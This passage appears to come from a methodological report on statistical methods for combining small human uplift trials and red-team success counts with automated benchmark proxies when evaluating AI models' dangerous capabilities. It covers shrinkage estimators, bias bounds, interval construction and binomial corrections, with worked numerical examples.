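A gap of 20 points is two standard errors, which occurs by chance about one time in twenty. If people actually succeed 20 points more often than the automated test suggests, the combined estimate removes about 15 of those points. This is the worst part of the table for an evaluator looking for one unusually dangerous capability, because the gap is large enough to matter but too small to stop the estimate from borrowing from the automated test.

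One remedy is Efron and Morris's limited translation, which would limit the movement to 10 points here with a cap of one standard error. Rosenman and colleagues suggest shrinking less in categories where outside information points to a larger bias, or using the trial alone wherever the gap exceeds a threshold. A threshold helps with the 60-point gap, but one low enough to help with the 20-point gap would also be triggered by ordinary noise.

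The analyst can also split the categories into groups and shrink each group separately, so that a large gap in one group does not reduce the borrowing in another. The analyst has to choose the groups before seeing the gaps. Each group needs at least three categories to keep the guarantee, so six harm types can make at most two groups.

Bias that all the categories share is easier to handle. If the automated test reads about 15 points low in every category, the analyst can estimate the average gap and add it to each proxy result before shrinking, much as Fay and Herriot's regression did. The drawback is that the shrinkage formula must then use k − 3 in place of k − 2. Green and Strawderman's formula omits this correction and treats a uniform bias as just as damaging as one that varies across categories.

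### Unequal variances

Real trials rarely have the same variance in every category, because some subgroups have more patients than others. *Improved estimation for multiple means with heterogeneous variances* (Green, Strawderman and colleagues, 2005) proposes two estimators for this case. The first uses one weight for all categories, (k − 2) divided by the sum of each squared gap over its variance. It dominates the trial estimates alone when the analyst divides each squared error by its variance, so that errors in noisy categories count for less. The second dominates for ordinary squared error, but it does so by shrinking noisy categories less than precise ones, even though noisy categories have the most to gain from shrinkage.

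Rosenman and colleagues looked for something more useful. They started from a version of Stein's unbiased estimate of risk. Write vᵢ for the variance in category i and V for the sum of these variances. If the analyst fixes a shared weight w in advance, an unbiased estimate of the total squared error is

V − 2wV + w²S

The first term is the error of the trial alone. The second credits the shrinkage for removing noise, and the third charges it for moving the estimates away from an unbiased result. The whole expression is smallest at

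w = V / S

Rosenman and colleagues call the resulting estimator κ1, and κ1+ when they cap the weight at 1. An analyst who cares more about some categories can multiply each variance and each squared gap by an importance weight dᵢ before adding them up.

With equal variances this weight is kv/S, whereas Green and Strawderman's is (k − 2)v/S. In the example with six gaps of 15 points, κ1 would use 0.44 instead of 0.30. Its weight is larger because the derivation treats w as fixed, although the analyst computes w from the same noisy gaps. κ1 therefore shrinks too much when there are few categories. Its reduction in total error (before capping) is 75% of Green and Strawderman's for six categories of equal variance, and 99% for twenty. Rosenman and colleagues also derive a corrected version, κ1*, which multiplies the weight by a factor estimated from the data. When all variances and importance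 weights are equal, that factor is 1 − 2/k, so κ1* reduces to Green and Strawderman's formula.

They prove that κ1 dominates the trial if

4 × (largest dᵢvᵢ) ≤ sum of all dᵢvᵢ

In words, no category may account for more than a quarter of the total weighted variance, so there must be at least four categories. The analyst can check this condition from the trial's variances without knowing anything about the proxy.

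The condition is easy to break. Suppose there are six harm types with similar success rates, and five of them have 40 human attempts each. The sixth then needs at least 24 attempts to meet the condition. With only 10, it would account for 44% of the total variance. The importance weights can also break the condition. If all six harm types have equal variances but the evaluator counts errors in one of them double, that one accounts for 2/7 of the total, or 29%, and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem therefore offers the least protection to an evaluator who cares about one harm type much more than the others.

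The second estimator, κ2, makes the borrowing weight in each category proportional to its variance, so that noisy categories borrow more. With equal importance weights, category i uses

wᵢ = vᵢ × (sum of vⱼ²) / (sum of vⱼ² × squared gapⱼ)

Here the condition applies to the squared variances, and no category may account for more than a quarter of their sum. In the same example, the sixth harm type would need 31 attempts instead of 24. This is consistent with Morris and Lysy's finding that an estimator cannot shrink noisy figures more and still dominate when the variances are very unequal. Another weakness is that the formula multiplies the gaps by the squared variances, so the noisiest categories mostly determine how trustworthy the proxy appears. A large gap in a precisely measured category is the best evidence of bias, but it has little effect on the result.

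Both conditions assume independent errors across categories, which fails when several treatment groups share one control group. Rosenman and Hunter (2026) cover this case for shrinkage toward zero in *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators*. They replace the largest variance with the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the estimates vary most. A shared control group makes this eigenvalue large because chance error in the control group shifts every estimate the same way. If all groups are the same size and equally variable, the eigenvalue is more than half the total variance for any number of treatments, so the condition fails. With eight treatment groups, the control group would need to be six times as large as each treatment group to meet the condition. The guarantee may therefore not hold when an evaluator compares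 several AI models with one internet-only group.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an estimator that fails one may still do better than the trial for most plausible biases. *Designing Experiments Toward Shrinkage Estimation* (Rosenman and Miratrix, 2022) reports that the capped κ2 routinely did better than the trial in the earlier simulations, even when its condition failed.

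### How much the proxy's quality matters

In the 2020 simulations, the trial had 1,000 subjects and the observational study had 10,000. An unrecorded characteristic affected both whether subjects took the treatment and how they fared. Rosenman and colleagues divided the subjects into 6 or 20 categories, of equal or unequal size, and ran each setting 500 times.

They first used the observational data without any adjustment. The proxy's total squared error was about 50 times the trial's with 6 categories and about 15 times with 20. Combining the two with their estimators cut the trial's error by only about 1% with 6 categories and 5% with 20.

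They then reweighted the observational data so that treated and untreated people were alike in their recorded characteristics. The unrecorded characteristic still caused some bias. With 6 categories, the proxy's error fell to about 1.4 times the trial's, and the savings rose to roughly 25%. With 20 categories, the proxy's error fell to about the same as the trial's, and the savings rose to roughly 40%.

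These figures agree well with Efron and Morris's bound, which implies savings of at least 0.9% and 5% for the unadjusted data, and 21% and 43% for the adjusted data, if all categories have the same variance. The choice of estimator made less difference. Green and colleagues' first estimator was slightly better in some settings, and κ1 or κ1* was slightly better in others. Only their second estimator, which shrinks noisy categories less, was clearly worse. An evaluator would gain more by making the automated test resemble the human task than by refining the formula.

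Rosenman and colleagues also propose a check on the weight computed from the data. The researcher works out how much hidden confounding would justify that weight. If the amount is implausibly small, the method gives the observational data too much weight, and the researcher can use the trial alone or set the weight from a more realistic amount. Evaluators of AI models could make a similar check. When the proxy has little noise, a weight of w on the proxy implies a typical bias of √((1 − w)/w) times the trial's standard error. If that standard error is 10 points, a weight of 0.8 is reasonable only if the proxy is typically within about 5 points of the truth.

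### A second pull, toward zero

Rosenman, Dominici and Miratrix (2023), in *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates*, add a further step. They treat the true effects as draws from a normal distribution around zero with variance η², and the biases as draws from another with variance γ². If the proxy's own sampling variance is negligible, the estimate for category i is

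aᵢ × [Hᵢ + wᵢ(Pᵢ − Hᵢ)]

wᵢ = vᵢ / (vᵢ + γ²)

aᵢ = η² / (η² + mᵢ), where mᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)vᵢ

The term in brackets is the familiar weighted average, and mᵢ is its expected squared error. The factor aᵢ then shrinks the average toward zero, and shrinks it more when the average is noisy or the true effects are generally small. The analyst estimates η² from how far the trial results spread beyond their sampling noise, and γ² from how far the gaps spread beyond theirs. Rosenman and colleagues offer four ways to do this, including maximum likelihood.

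The researchers tested the method on the Women's Health Initiative, a study of hormone therapy after menopause that began in 1991. Its trial randomly assigned 16,608 women to take oestrogen and progestin or a placebo, and its observational part followed 53,054 comparable women, about a third of whom took the hormones. The outcome was coronary heart disease. They repeatedly sampled the full trial to simulate small trials, combined each with a sample of the observational data, and treated the full trial's results as the truth. They did this for seven ways of dividing the women into subgroups, with the number of subgroups ranging from 2 to 30.

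With 1,000 women in each small trial, the error from the observational data alone was between 9% and 51% of the trial's. κ1 and κ2 also did far better than the trial, but typically no better than the observational data alone. The maximum-likelihood version of double shrinkage reduced the error to between 8% and 21% of the trial's.

With 8,000 women, the trial was usually the better source. The table gives each method's squared error as a percentage of the trial's.

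| Subgroups | Observational data alone | κ1+ | κ2+ | Green and colleagues' first estimator | Double shrinkage (maximum likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 69% | 62% | 100% | 25% |
| 3 | 152% | 83% | 95% | 84% | 44% |
| 5 | 173% | 77% | 144% | 77% | 27% |
| 6 | 233% | 87% | 127% | 80% | 64% |
| 10 | 148% | 68% | 103% | 64% | 34% |
| 15 | 121% | 62% | 104% | 59% | 28% |
| 30 | 157% | 78% | 147% | 67% | 39% |

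κ2+ was worse than the trial alone in five of the seven divisions, by as much as 47%. These results count against the earlier impression that it is safe when its condition fails. The shared-weight κ1+ never did worse than the trial, even with two or three subgroups, where it has no guarantee. For a small trial with uneven categories, κ1+ looks like the safer choice. Green and colleagues' estimator does nothing with two subgroups because k − 2 is then zero.

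The double-shrinkage results are impressive, but it is unclear how much the observational data contributed. Rosenman and colleagues did not include a method that shrinks the trial results toward zero and ignores the observational data. When the true effects are small and the trial is noisy, shrinking toward zero alone could remove much of the error.

Shrinking toward zero is also questionable for measuring danger, because zero uplift means the model gives no help. Suppose human trials show an uplift of 30 points with a standard error of 10, and a proxy gives 20 points. If biases and true uplifts both have a typical size of 10 points, the weighted average is 25 and aᵢ is 0.67, so the final estimate is about 17 points, lower than either measurement. This is the right answer if most models give little help, but if the model being tested is the first that gives a lot, the estimate will be much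 too low. Rosenman and colleagues mention shrinking toward another fixed point as an extension.

### Intervals that can miss individual categories

An evaluator usually wants a range as well as a best estimate. Rosenman and colleagues cite Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), who showed that if the size of the bias is unknown, no method can use a proxy to produce intervals shorter than the trial's own and still guarantee that each one covers its true value 95% of the time.

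Rosenman and colleagues therefore aim for a weaker property called empirical Bayes coverage. The intervals must cover 95% of the true values on average across the categories, but they may miss the true value in a particular category more than 5% of the time. In the Women's Health Initiative tests, their intervals were 15% to 50% shorter than the trial's, and average coverage was close to or above 95%.

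The 95% intervals for individual subgroups sometimes had very poor coverage. With 8,000 women in 15 subgroups, the worst-covered subgroup's interval contained the true value between 71% and 85% of the time, depending on the version. With 30 subgroups, the figure was between 9% and 48%. The 9% came from the maximum-likelihood version, which had some of the best point estimates. If a decision depends on one harm category, the evaluator should report the human trial's own interval for that category, even when the combined estimate is the better guess.

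*Data Integration for Estimating Subgroup-Specific Conditional Average Treatment Effects* (Yang, Dempsey and Mukherjee, 2026) estimates how well the obesity drug tirzepatide works in groups defined by both race and sex, some of which were small. Two trials of a related drug, semaglutide, had reported results by race and by sex but not by the two combined. The paper's James-Stein estimator borrows from these coarser results and, under mild conditions, dominates the single-trial estimates. An evaluator could use the same idea when a benchmark gives one score for all of biology but the human trial reports several tasks separately.

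Among white participants, semaglutide reduced body weight by 13.1% in the trial of people without diabetes and by 7.2% in the trial of people with it, so the proxy bias depended heavily on which trial supplied the proxy. With the borrowed data, Yang and colleagues found a significantly larger effect of tirzepatide in white women than in Asian women, a difference that was not significant in the tirzepatide trial alone. Dominance in total error does not show that this difference is real, and a further trial would be a better test.

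Rosenman and Miratrix warn that researchers who expect to borrow from observational data may be inclined to recruit few people in the categories those data cover well. If the data turn out to be fraudulent or badly confounded, the researchers have little trial data in those categories to use instead. Rosenman and Miratrix therefore build limits into their designs to keep trials "detachable", meaning that researchers can still analyse them without the observational data. For AI evaluations, this means keeping enough human attempts in every harm category to give a usable estimate without the benchmark. This matters even more when the trial measures only one rate, because the Stein-type guarantee generally does not extend to a single quantity, as *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026) points out.

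## One capability, one rate: combining two estimates of a single number

Some trials test only one task, such as whether novices can complete a particular laboratory protocol. The evaluator then has one human estimate and perhaps one automated result to compare it with. The human estimate is admissible in this case, so any method of borrowing from the automated result that reduces expected error at some levels of proxy bias increases it at others. The evaluator has to choose a method without knowing the bias.

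### Why the guarantee disappears

With normal errors, the human estimate is admissible for one value but not for three. The one-value case can be proved by contradiction. Suppose some rule never did worse than the human estimate and did better by a fixed amount over some range of true values. If the true value is drawn from a normal distribution centred on the proxy, with a very large variance A, the best possible rule for that distribution lowers the average MSE by v²/(v + A), or roughly v²/A. The supposed rule gains its fixed amount whenever the true value falls in its range, which happens with a probability proportional to 1/√A. As A grows, 1/√A shrinks more slowly than 1/A, so the supposed rule would eventually beat the best possible one, which is impossible.

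With three values, the chance that they all fall in a fixed region is proportional to 1/A^1.5. This shrinks faster than 1/A, so the contradiction disappears and the argument does not rule out the James-Stein estimator.

Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026) show in *Introducing the b-value* that if an evaluator estimates the bias from the gap P − H and subtracts it, the result no longer depends on the proxy. The combined estimate is H + w(P − H) and its estimated bias is w(P − H), so subtracting the bias leaves H.

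### A reference estimator

Oberst and colleagues take the best weight for a known bias, v/(v + b²), and put the squared gap in place of the squared bias. If the two results are independent and the proxy has negligible noise, the weight is

w = v / (v + (P − H)²)

In the general version, the numerator is v minus the covariance of the two results, and the denominator is the squared gap plus the variance of the gap. The resulting estimator is called the reference estimator because it has no settings to choose and is a convenient standard of comparison.

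Suppose the human estimate has a standard error of 10 points. If the proxy differs from it by 10 points, the proxy's weight is 0.5 and the estimate moves 5 points toward the proxy. A gap of 20 points gives a weight of 0.2 and a move of 4 points, and a gap of 30 points gives a weight of 0.1 and a move of 3 points. The largest possible move is half a standard error, which occurs when the gap equals one standard error.

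This limits the damage that a bad proxy can do. Whatever the proxy's bias, the combined estimate's root mean squared error is at most 1.5 times that of the human trial, so its MSE is at most 1.5² = 2.25 times as high. Oberst and colleagues prove this bound by imagining an adversary who sees the human estimate and places the proxy wherever it will do the most harm. The MSE bound is lower when the proxy is noisier, and is 1.83 for two independent results with equal variances.

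The same caution limits the gain when the proxy is exactly right. Sampling noise in the human trial still produces a gap between the two estimates, which the formula treats as evidence of bias. As a result, the MSE falls by 53%, whereas an evaluator who knew that the proxy was perfect could eliminate the error.

### Where borrowing helps and where it harms

Oberst and colleagues compare methods by their performance curves, which plot relative MSE against the proxy's bias. Relative MSE is the MSE of the combined estimate divided by that of the unbiased estimate alone. The bias threshold is the point where the curve rises above 1 and using the proxy starts to increase the error, and the highest point of the curve is the method's worst case.

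In one simulation, each estimate was an average of 1,000 observations and both had the same variance. The reference estimator helped until the bias reached about two standard errors. Biases between three and five standard errors were the most harmful for this estimator and most of the others, because they are large but can still be mistaken for sampling noise. With a much larger bias, the two estimates differ so much that most methods hardly use the proxy.

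When the proxy comes from thousands of automated runs, it adds little noise to the gap, and the harmful range starts at a smaller bias. With no proxy noise, the reference estimator stops helping at a bias of about 1.5 standard errors. It does worst at about 2.7 standard errors, where its MSE is 25% higher than the human trial's. For a trial of 20 attempts at a true rate of 5%, these biases are roughly 7 and 13 percentage points.

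The next table gives the relative MSE of several methods for normal errors and a proxy without noise. Values below 1 favour borrowing.

| Method | No bias | 1 standard error | 2 standard errors | 3 standard errors | 5 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision weighting | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 | 25.00 |
| Test-then-pool, threshold 1.96 | 0.28 | 1.26 | 2.44 | 1.95 | 1.02 |
| Soft-thresholding, threshold 1.96 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 2.86 | 4.31 | 4.84 |
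| Soft-thresholding, threshold 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 1.28 | 1.47 | 1.49 |
| Clipped shrinkage | 0.33 | 0.86 | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.14 |
| Reference estimator | 0.47 | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.12 |

Because the proxy has no noise here, precision weighting simply replaces the human estimate with it.

In test-then-pool, the analyst first tests whether the two estimates differ significantly. If they don't, the analyst averages them, weighted by precision. If they do, the analyst uses the human estimate alone. The weakness of this method is that a small trial has little power to detect a difference. If the bias is two standard errors, the test misses it about half the time, and the analyst then pools the human estimate with a badly biased proxy.

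Soft-thresholding also pools the results when the gap is below the threshold. Above it, the analyst moves the human estimate toward the proxy by a fixed distance instead of using the human estimate alone. With a noiseless proxy, this means adopting the proxy but never moving more than the threshold distance from the human estimate, much like Efron and Morris's cap. Because the move doesn't shrink as the gap widens, a threshold of 1.96 leaves an error of 1.96 standard errors in the estimate however obvious the proxy's bias is, and the relative MSE approaches 1 + 1.96² = 4.84.

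Clipped shrinkage applies Rosenman and colleagues' capped weight to a single number. The weight is v divided by the squared gap, up to a maximum of 1. Without the cap, the method never beat the unbiased estimate in Oberst and colleagues' example.

Oberst and colleagues repeated the comparison for several hundred combinations of sample size, variance and correlation. The reference estimator had the highest bias threshold in every combination. No other method improved on both its best case and its worst case.

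Lin and colleagues prefer soft-thresholding, which they say has the lowest worst-case risk of the three methods they study. The table shows that this depends on the threshold. At 1.96, the default in their examples, soft-thresholding has a higher worst-case MSE than test-then-pool. At 0.7, it has the same best case as test-then-pool but raises the MSE by at most 49%, compared with about 146% for test-then-pool. With that lower threshold, it is a reasonable alternative to the reference estimator, with a larger gain if the proxy is accurate and a larger loss if it isn't.

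Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, give a theoretical reason to use soft-thresholding. They compare each estimator with one designed by an analyst who knows an upper limit on the bias, and find that soft-thresholding comes close to the smallest possible loss from not knowing that limit. An estimator chosen this way can still have a high worst-case error, so they propose a constrained version in which the analyst first sets the highest acceptable worst-case error. This order seems sensible for safety work, where evaluators may find it easier to agree on a tolerable loss than on a likely bias.

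### Checking the tolerable bias in advance

A threshold in standard errors is hard to interpret unless the evaluator can relate it to a plausible cause of bias. Oberst and colleagues show one way to do this with a simulation based on SPRINT, a trial of two blood-pressure targets. In the trial, patients with the stricter target had fewer heart attacks, strokes and related events. In the simulation, the stricter target's true effect was to reduce the risk of these events by 1.64 percentage points.

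The simulated trial had 9,361 patients, as many as the original, and the simulated observational study had 100,000. Chronic kidney disease was the hidden source of bias. Oberst and colleagues took its effect on outcomes from the original trial's published figures and varied how much more often doctors gave the stricter target to patients with the disease. They ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 20 settings.

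The reference estimator was more accurate than the trial alone as long as having the disease multiplied the odds of stricter treatment by less than about 2.7, the point at which 62% of patients with the disease and 38% of the others would receive the stricter treatment. Above that threshold, the two methods performed similarly. The tolerable amount of confounding fell slightly as the observational study grew, because the estimator gives more weight to a more precise proxy.

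A doctor could judge whether a difference between 62% and 38% is realistic, which is easier than judging a bias in standard errors. An evaluator could run a similar simulation for an automated test, varying how often a skilled user would succeed where the test's fixed prompts fail. If plausible values put the bias above the threshold, Oberst and colleagues advise against combining the results at all.

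### Intervals need a limit on the bias

An evaluator who reports a rate also needs to report its uncertainty, and the proxy helps less with the uncertainty than with the rate. An analyst who knew a limit on the proxy's bias would pool the data if the limit was low enough and otherwise use the trial alone. In *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021) show that a soft-thresholding estimator nearly matches the accuracy of this strategy without being given the limit. Their result ignores logarithmic factors, which can matter more than the theoretical convergence rate in a trial with 20 attempts. They also prove that no method for constructing confidence intervals can generally come this close without the limit.

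If the proxy's bias could be any size, the proxy is compatible with every true value. If an automated test gives 20%, the true rate could be 5% with a bias of 15 points or 60% with a bias of −40 points. An interval that covers the truth 95% of the time in all such cases must rely on the human data. With normally distributed errors, the evaluator can reduce its average length by at most 15% for true values near the proxy, and the interval then becomes longer for other true values.

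Lin and colleagues therefore ask the analyst to assume a limit on the bias and calculate the interval for many different limits. For precision weighting, let r be the variance of the human estimate divided by that of the proxy, and let B be the assumed limit in standard errors of the human estimate. The interval extends L/√(1 + r) standard errors on each side of the combined estimate, where L satisfies

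Φ(L − rB/√(1 + r)) − Φ(−L − rB/√(1 + r)) = 0.95

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. When B is 0, L is the usual 1.96. L increases with B so that the interval still covers the true value 95% of the time under the worst bias allowed.

One of their examples has an unbiased estimate of 1 with a standard error of 1, and a biased estimate of 2 with a tenth of the variance. If one unit stands for 10 percentage points, the human trial shows an uplift of 10 points with a standard error of 10, and the automated test shows 20 points with a standard error of about 3. The trial's 95% interval runs from −10 to 30 points, so the trial alone can't exclude zero uplift. The gap between the two estimates is below the soft-thresholding threshold, so both methods in the table give a combined estimate of 19 points.

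| Assumed limit on the bias | Interval from precision weighting | Interval from soft-thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 to 25 | 13 to 25 |
| 10 points | 5 to 33 | 5 to 33 |
| 20 points | −4 to 42 | −3 to 41 |
| No limit | unlimited | −16 to 54 |

The b-value is the smallest assumed limit on the automated test's bias at which the interval includes zero, measured in standard errors of the unbiased estimate. For soft-thresholding it is about 1.6 here, or 16 points. A reader can conclude that the model gives some uplift if they believe the automated test is accurate to within 16 points, but not otherwise. At that limit, the soft-thresholding interval is almost as long as the trial's own. With no limit, it is 79% longer, so an evaluator who won't assume one is better off using the trial's interval.

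The paper also applies the method to a well-known study of schooling and earnings. Ordinary regression gives a precise estimate of the return to a year of school, but it may be biased because people who stay in school differ in other ways. A second estimate uses quarter of birth, which affects how long people must stay in school. It avoids this bias if its own assumptions hold, but it is much noisier. The quarter-of-birth estimate by itself excluded a zero return for the full sample of men but not for Black men. For Black men, the combined estimates excluded zero only if the assumed bias was small.

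For a dangerous capability, it is often more useful to ask whether the evaluator can rule out a large uplift, which Lin and colleagues' one-sided bounds address. Suppose the human trial shows an uplift of 20 points with a standard error of 10, the automated test shows 10 points with a tenth of the trial's variance, and the developer wants to show that uplift is below 30 points. The trial alone can't show this, because its one-sided 95% upper bound is 36 points. Weighting the two estimates by precision gives an upper bound of 16 points if the automated test has no bias. That bound rises by 0.91 points for each point of bias allowed and reaches 30 points when the allowed bias is 15.5 points. The safety claim therefore depends on the assumption that the automated test understates uplift by less than 15.5 points, and reporting that figure would let readers judge the assumption.

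### Using many past experiments

But evaluators rarely have only two numbers. They may also have results from earlier experiments that could teach them about the bias. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* studies a company that has run many online experiments and wants to estimate the effect of one new change. Each past experiment tested a slightly different change, so its result is a biased estimate of the new effect. For an AI evaluator, the past experiments could be uplift trials of earlier models.

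The pooled-bias estimator works in four steps:

1. The analyst randomly splits the data from every experiment, including the current one, into a pilot part and a testing part.
2. For each past experiment, the analyst estimates the bias as the gap between its pilot average and the current experiment's pilot average.
3. The analyst averages these gaps, giving more weight to more precise experiments, and uses the average to set the borrowing weights.
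4. The analyst applies the weights to the testing data.

An earlier version in the same paper estimates a separate bias for each past experiment, which can fit the weights to chance errors in the pilot data. Using the single average reduces this problem.

As the number of past experiments grows, the total borrowing weight approaches

w = v / (v + (average bias − pilot error)²)

Here v is the estimated variance of the current experiment's testing average, and the pilot error is the chance error in its pilot average. This is essentially the reference estimator again. A large archive removes the proxy's noise, but the analyst still measures the bias against the same small current experiment, whose noise remains.

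The paper's gated estimator, which doesn't split the data, pools all past and current observations if the average of the past results does not differ significantly from the current average. Otherwise, it uses the current experiment alone. This is test-then-pool with many past experiments as the proxy.

Neither estimator requires past biases to predict new ones, because both compare the past results directly with the current data. But they rely on the average bias being small, and the analysis assumes that an experiment's bias is unrelated to its size or precision. According to the paper, that assumption can fail when older experiments are larger and, because products and users change, less relevant.

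In the paper's simulations, the current experiment had 100 observations and a standard error of 0.8, and up to 80 past experiments had 100 to 150 observations each. The average bias was either 0.15 or 5, which is about 0.2 or 6 standard errors. For the small bias and a very large archive, the paper's formulas imply that the pooled-bias estimator cuts MSE by about 70% and the gated estimator by a little over half. For the large bias, the gated estimator falls back on the current experiment and has almost the same MSE as that experiment alone, while the pooled-bias estimator has about 4.5 times that MSE. The increase comes from splitting the data, which leaves only 20 of the 100 current observations in the final estimate. An average of 20 observations has five times the variance of an average of 100.

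These simulations show good results at biases of 0.2 and 6 standard errors, but they leave out the intermediate biases that do the most harm. At an average bias of two standard errors, the paper's formula gives the gated estimator nearly twice the MSE of the current experiment alone.

### Earlier models measured both ways

Past experiments are more informative if each measured the same thing with both the proxy and the direct method. Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, use such paired measurements to learn how the proxy's bias varies. For AI evaluation, a pair would be a human trial and an automated test of the same earlier model on the same task.

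They assume that the biases in different cases come from one normal distribution. Its mean is the average past gap between proxy and direct result. Its variance, A, is the variance of those gaps minus the part that sampling error would produce, or 0 if the result is negative. The interval for a new case is then

(proxy − mean bias) ± 1.96 × √(variance of the proxy + A)

The calculation needs only summary results and their variances, which evaluators are more likely to keep than individual records. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues designed the method for new cases where only the proxy is available. An evaluator who also has a new human trial can average it with the corrected proxy, giving the proxy a weight of v/(v + A) if the mean bias is well known. This is the Fay-Herriot method with earlier models in place of towns.

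Suppose every human trial has a standard error of 10 points, the automated tests have negligible noise, and the bias varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 points. After five earlier pairs of human and automated results, the estimated average bias has a standard error of 5 points. The corrected proxy then has an error variance of 25 + 25 = 50, compared with 100 for the new human trial. The best weight on the proxy is 100/150, or 0.67, and the combined estimate has an MSE 67% lower than the human trial alone.

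That calculation treats the standard deviation of 5 points as known, but five pairs are too few to estimate it. With these figures, the formula for A returns zero 59% of the time, which would suggest that the bias never changes. If the true standard deviation were 10 points, it would still return zero 36% of the time. When there are few past cases, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues recommend resampling them to account for this uncertainty. They also suggest hiding each past case in turn, predicting it from the others, and checking whether the predicted interval overlaps the interval from direct measurement. This test is lenient when the human trials are small, because wide intervals overlap easily.

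Past pairs can also help an evaluator choose between automated tests. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and D'Amour (2023) use past randomised experiments to construct the proxy that best tracks a slow or noisy outcome. They found that the best proxy depends on the size of the new experiment. The benchmark that best supplements a trial of 20 people may therefore not be the best for a trial of 500.

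Few evaluators have enough pairs for any of this. Anthropic compared biologists assisted by Mythos Preview with the model working alone, which gives one pair, measured in critical failures. A developer that runs human trials only for its most capable models may need years to collect ten. The pairs must also use the same task, similar participants and the same automated test. If the developer replaces a benchmark that has become too easy for its models, it starts with no pairs for the new one.

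The bias must also remain stable. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues state that no method can guarantee coverage for each new case if the bias can vary arbitrarily between cases, so they aim for correct coverage on average. In the example above, if the new model's bias is 30 points away from the historical average, using the weight of 0.67 gives an MSE more than four times that of the new human trial alone.

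Such a change in bias is plausible when a model is much more capable than its predecessors. If a benchmark's scores have already reached their ceiling, they cannot rise with the new model, even if people achieve far more with its help. A correction based on earlier models would then make the estimate too low for the model that matters most. An evaluator can limit the error by applying the reference estimator to the corrected proxy, which keeps the MSE below 2.25 times that of the human trial, however much the bias has changed.

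## Twenty attempts per harm category: pass-or-fail counts and missed dangers

Stein-type estimators and the reference estimator assume that the human estimate has normal errors and a known variance. A red-team exercise may violate both assumptions because each attempt either succeeds or fails, most attempts at a dangerous task fail, and the evaluator has to estimate both the success rate and the variance from the same few successes.

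In a hypothetical exercise, red-teamers make 20 attempts in each of six harm categories and succeed in 8 of the 120. An automated test gives a proxy with negligible noise for each category. Suppose the evaluator knows that the proxy is typically off by 5 percentage points, so only the variances of the human rates are uncertain. The Fay-Herriot borrowing weight for a category is then v/(v + 25), where v is the variance of its human rate in squared percentage points.

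The table compares two ways of finding v. The first puts each category's observed rate into the formula p(1 − p)/20. The second uses the overall success rate, 8/120 or 6.7%, for every category, so each has v = 31 and a weight of 0.55.

| Invented category | Successes in 20 | Proxy | Weight from own variance | Estimate from own variance | Estimate from pooled variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen handling | 0 | 2% | 0 | 0% | 1.1% |
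| Chemical synthesis | 0 | 6% | 0 | 0% | 3.3% |
| Network intrusion | 1 | 3% | 0.49 | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Malware | 1 | 9% | 0.49 | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| Fraud | 2 | 4% | 0.64 | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Phishing | 4 | 8% | 0.76 | 10.9% | 13.3% |

### Zero successes, zero variance

With no successes, the first method gives a variance of 0 × 1/20 = 0. It therefore treats the human result as exact and gives the proxy no weight, so the estimate stays at 0% whatever the automated test found. But 20 failures in a row are only weak evidence that the true success rate is 0%. They would occur 36% of the time if the true rate were 5%, and 12% of the time if it were 10%.

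Phishing has the opposite problem. It has the most successes and so the largest estimated variance, which moves its estimate furthest toward the proxy. The method therefore gives the proxy the most weight where testers succeeded most often and no weight where they never succeeded. This biases the combined estimate downward even when the proxy is perfect. If the true rate and the proxy are both 5%, the human rate averages 5%, but the combined estimate averages 3.8%.

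Green and colleagues' first estimator divides each squared gap by its variance. A single category with no successes has an estimated variance of zero, which makes the sum infinite and stops borrowing in all six categories. Rosenman and colleagues' κ1 adds up the variances before dividing, so errors in them partly cancel. Its shared weight here is 0.72, or 0.78 with the pooled variance.

The usual 95% interval for a proportion has the same defect: it has no width when there are no successes. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (Lei and Si, 2025) describes a well-known correction by Agresti and Coull that adds two successes and two failures before applying the formula. For 0 successes in 20, this gives a variance of 32 squared percentage points and an interval that reaches 19%. The correction would let the two categories with no successes borrow, but phishing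 would have a variance of 78 and still borrow the most.

### Repairing the variances

Smoothing the variances, as in the last column of the table, keeps a category's chance results from affecting its weight. The evaluator can do this by pooling all the categories or by predicting each variance from auxiliary data. Pooling understates the variance of a category whose true rate is unusually high. The estimate for that category then relies less on the proxy than it ideally would, which is usually the safer error when the proxy is too low.

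Another fix is to use the arcsine of the square root of the observed rate, which has a variance of about 1/(4n) for n attempts, whatever the true rate. Efron and Morris used a transformation of this kind for the 18 batters. The approximation is less accurate for rare events. With 20 attempts, the actual variance is 63% higher than 1/(4n) at a true rate of 5% and about a third lower at 1%. The transformation also changes how far an estimate moves. Moving halfway from 0% to a proxy of 6% gives 1.5% on the arcsine scale, compared with 3% on the original scale.

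The beta-binomial model avoids the normal approximation altogether. It treats each count as binomial and assumes that the true rates vary around the proxy according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. For x successes in n attempts and a proxy m, the estimate is

(x + Km) / (n + K)

The proxy counts as K additional attempts with a success rate of m. Its weight, K/(n + K), depends on the number of human attempts, n, but not on how many succeeded. The bias has variance m(1 − m)/(K + 1), so a proxy that gives a 5% success rate and is typically off by 5 percentage points counts as K = 18 attempts. With n = 20, its weight is 0.47.

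The evaluator still has to estimate K, and six categories provide little information about it. More categories would help, but *Compound Estimation for Binomials* (Chen and Lei, 2025) points out that the counts never fully reveal how the true rates are distributed. With 20 attempts each, even an unlimited number of categories would show only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p²⁰, while the best estimate also depends on the average of p²¹. Assuming a beta distribution supplies the missing average, but the evaluator cannot fully check that assumption against the data.

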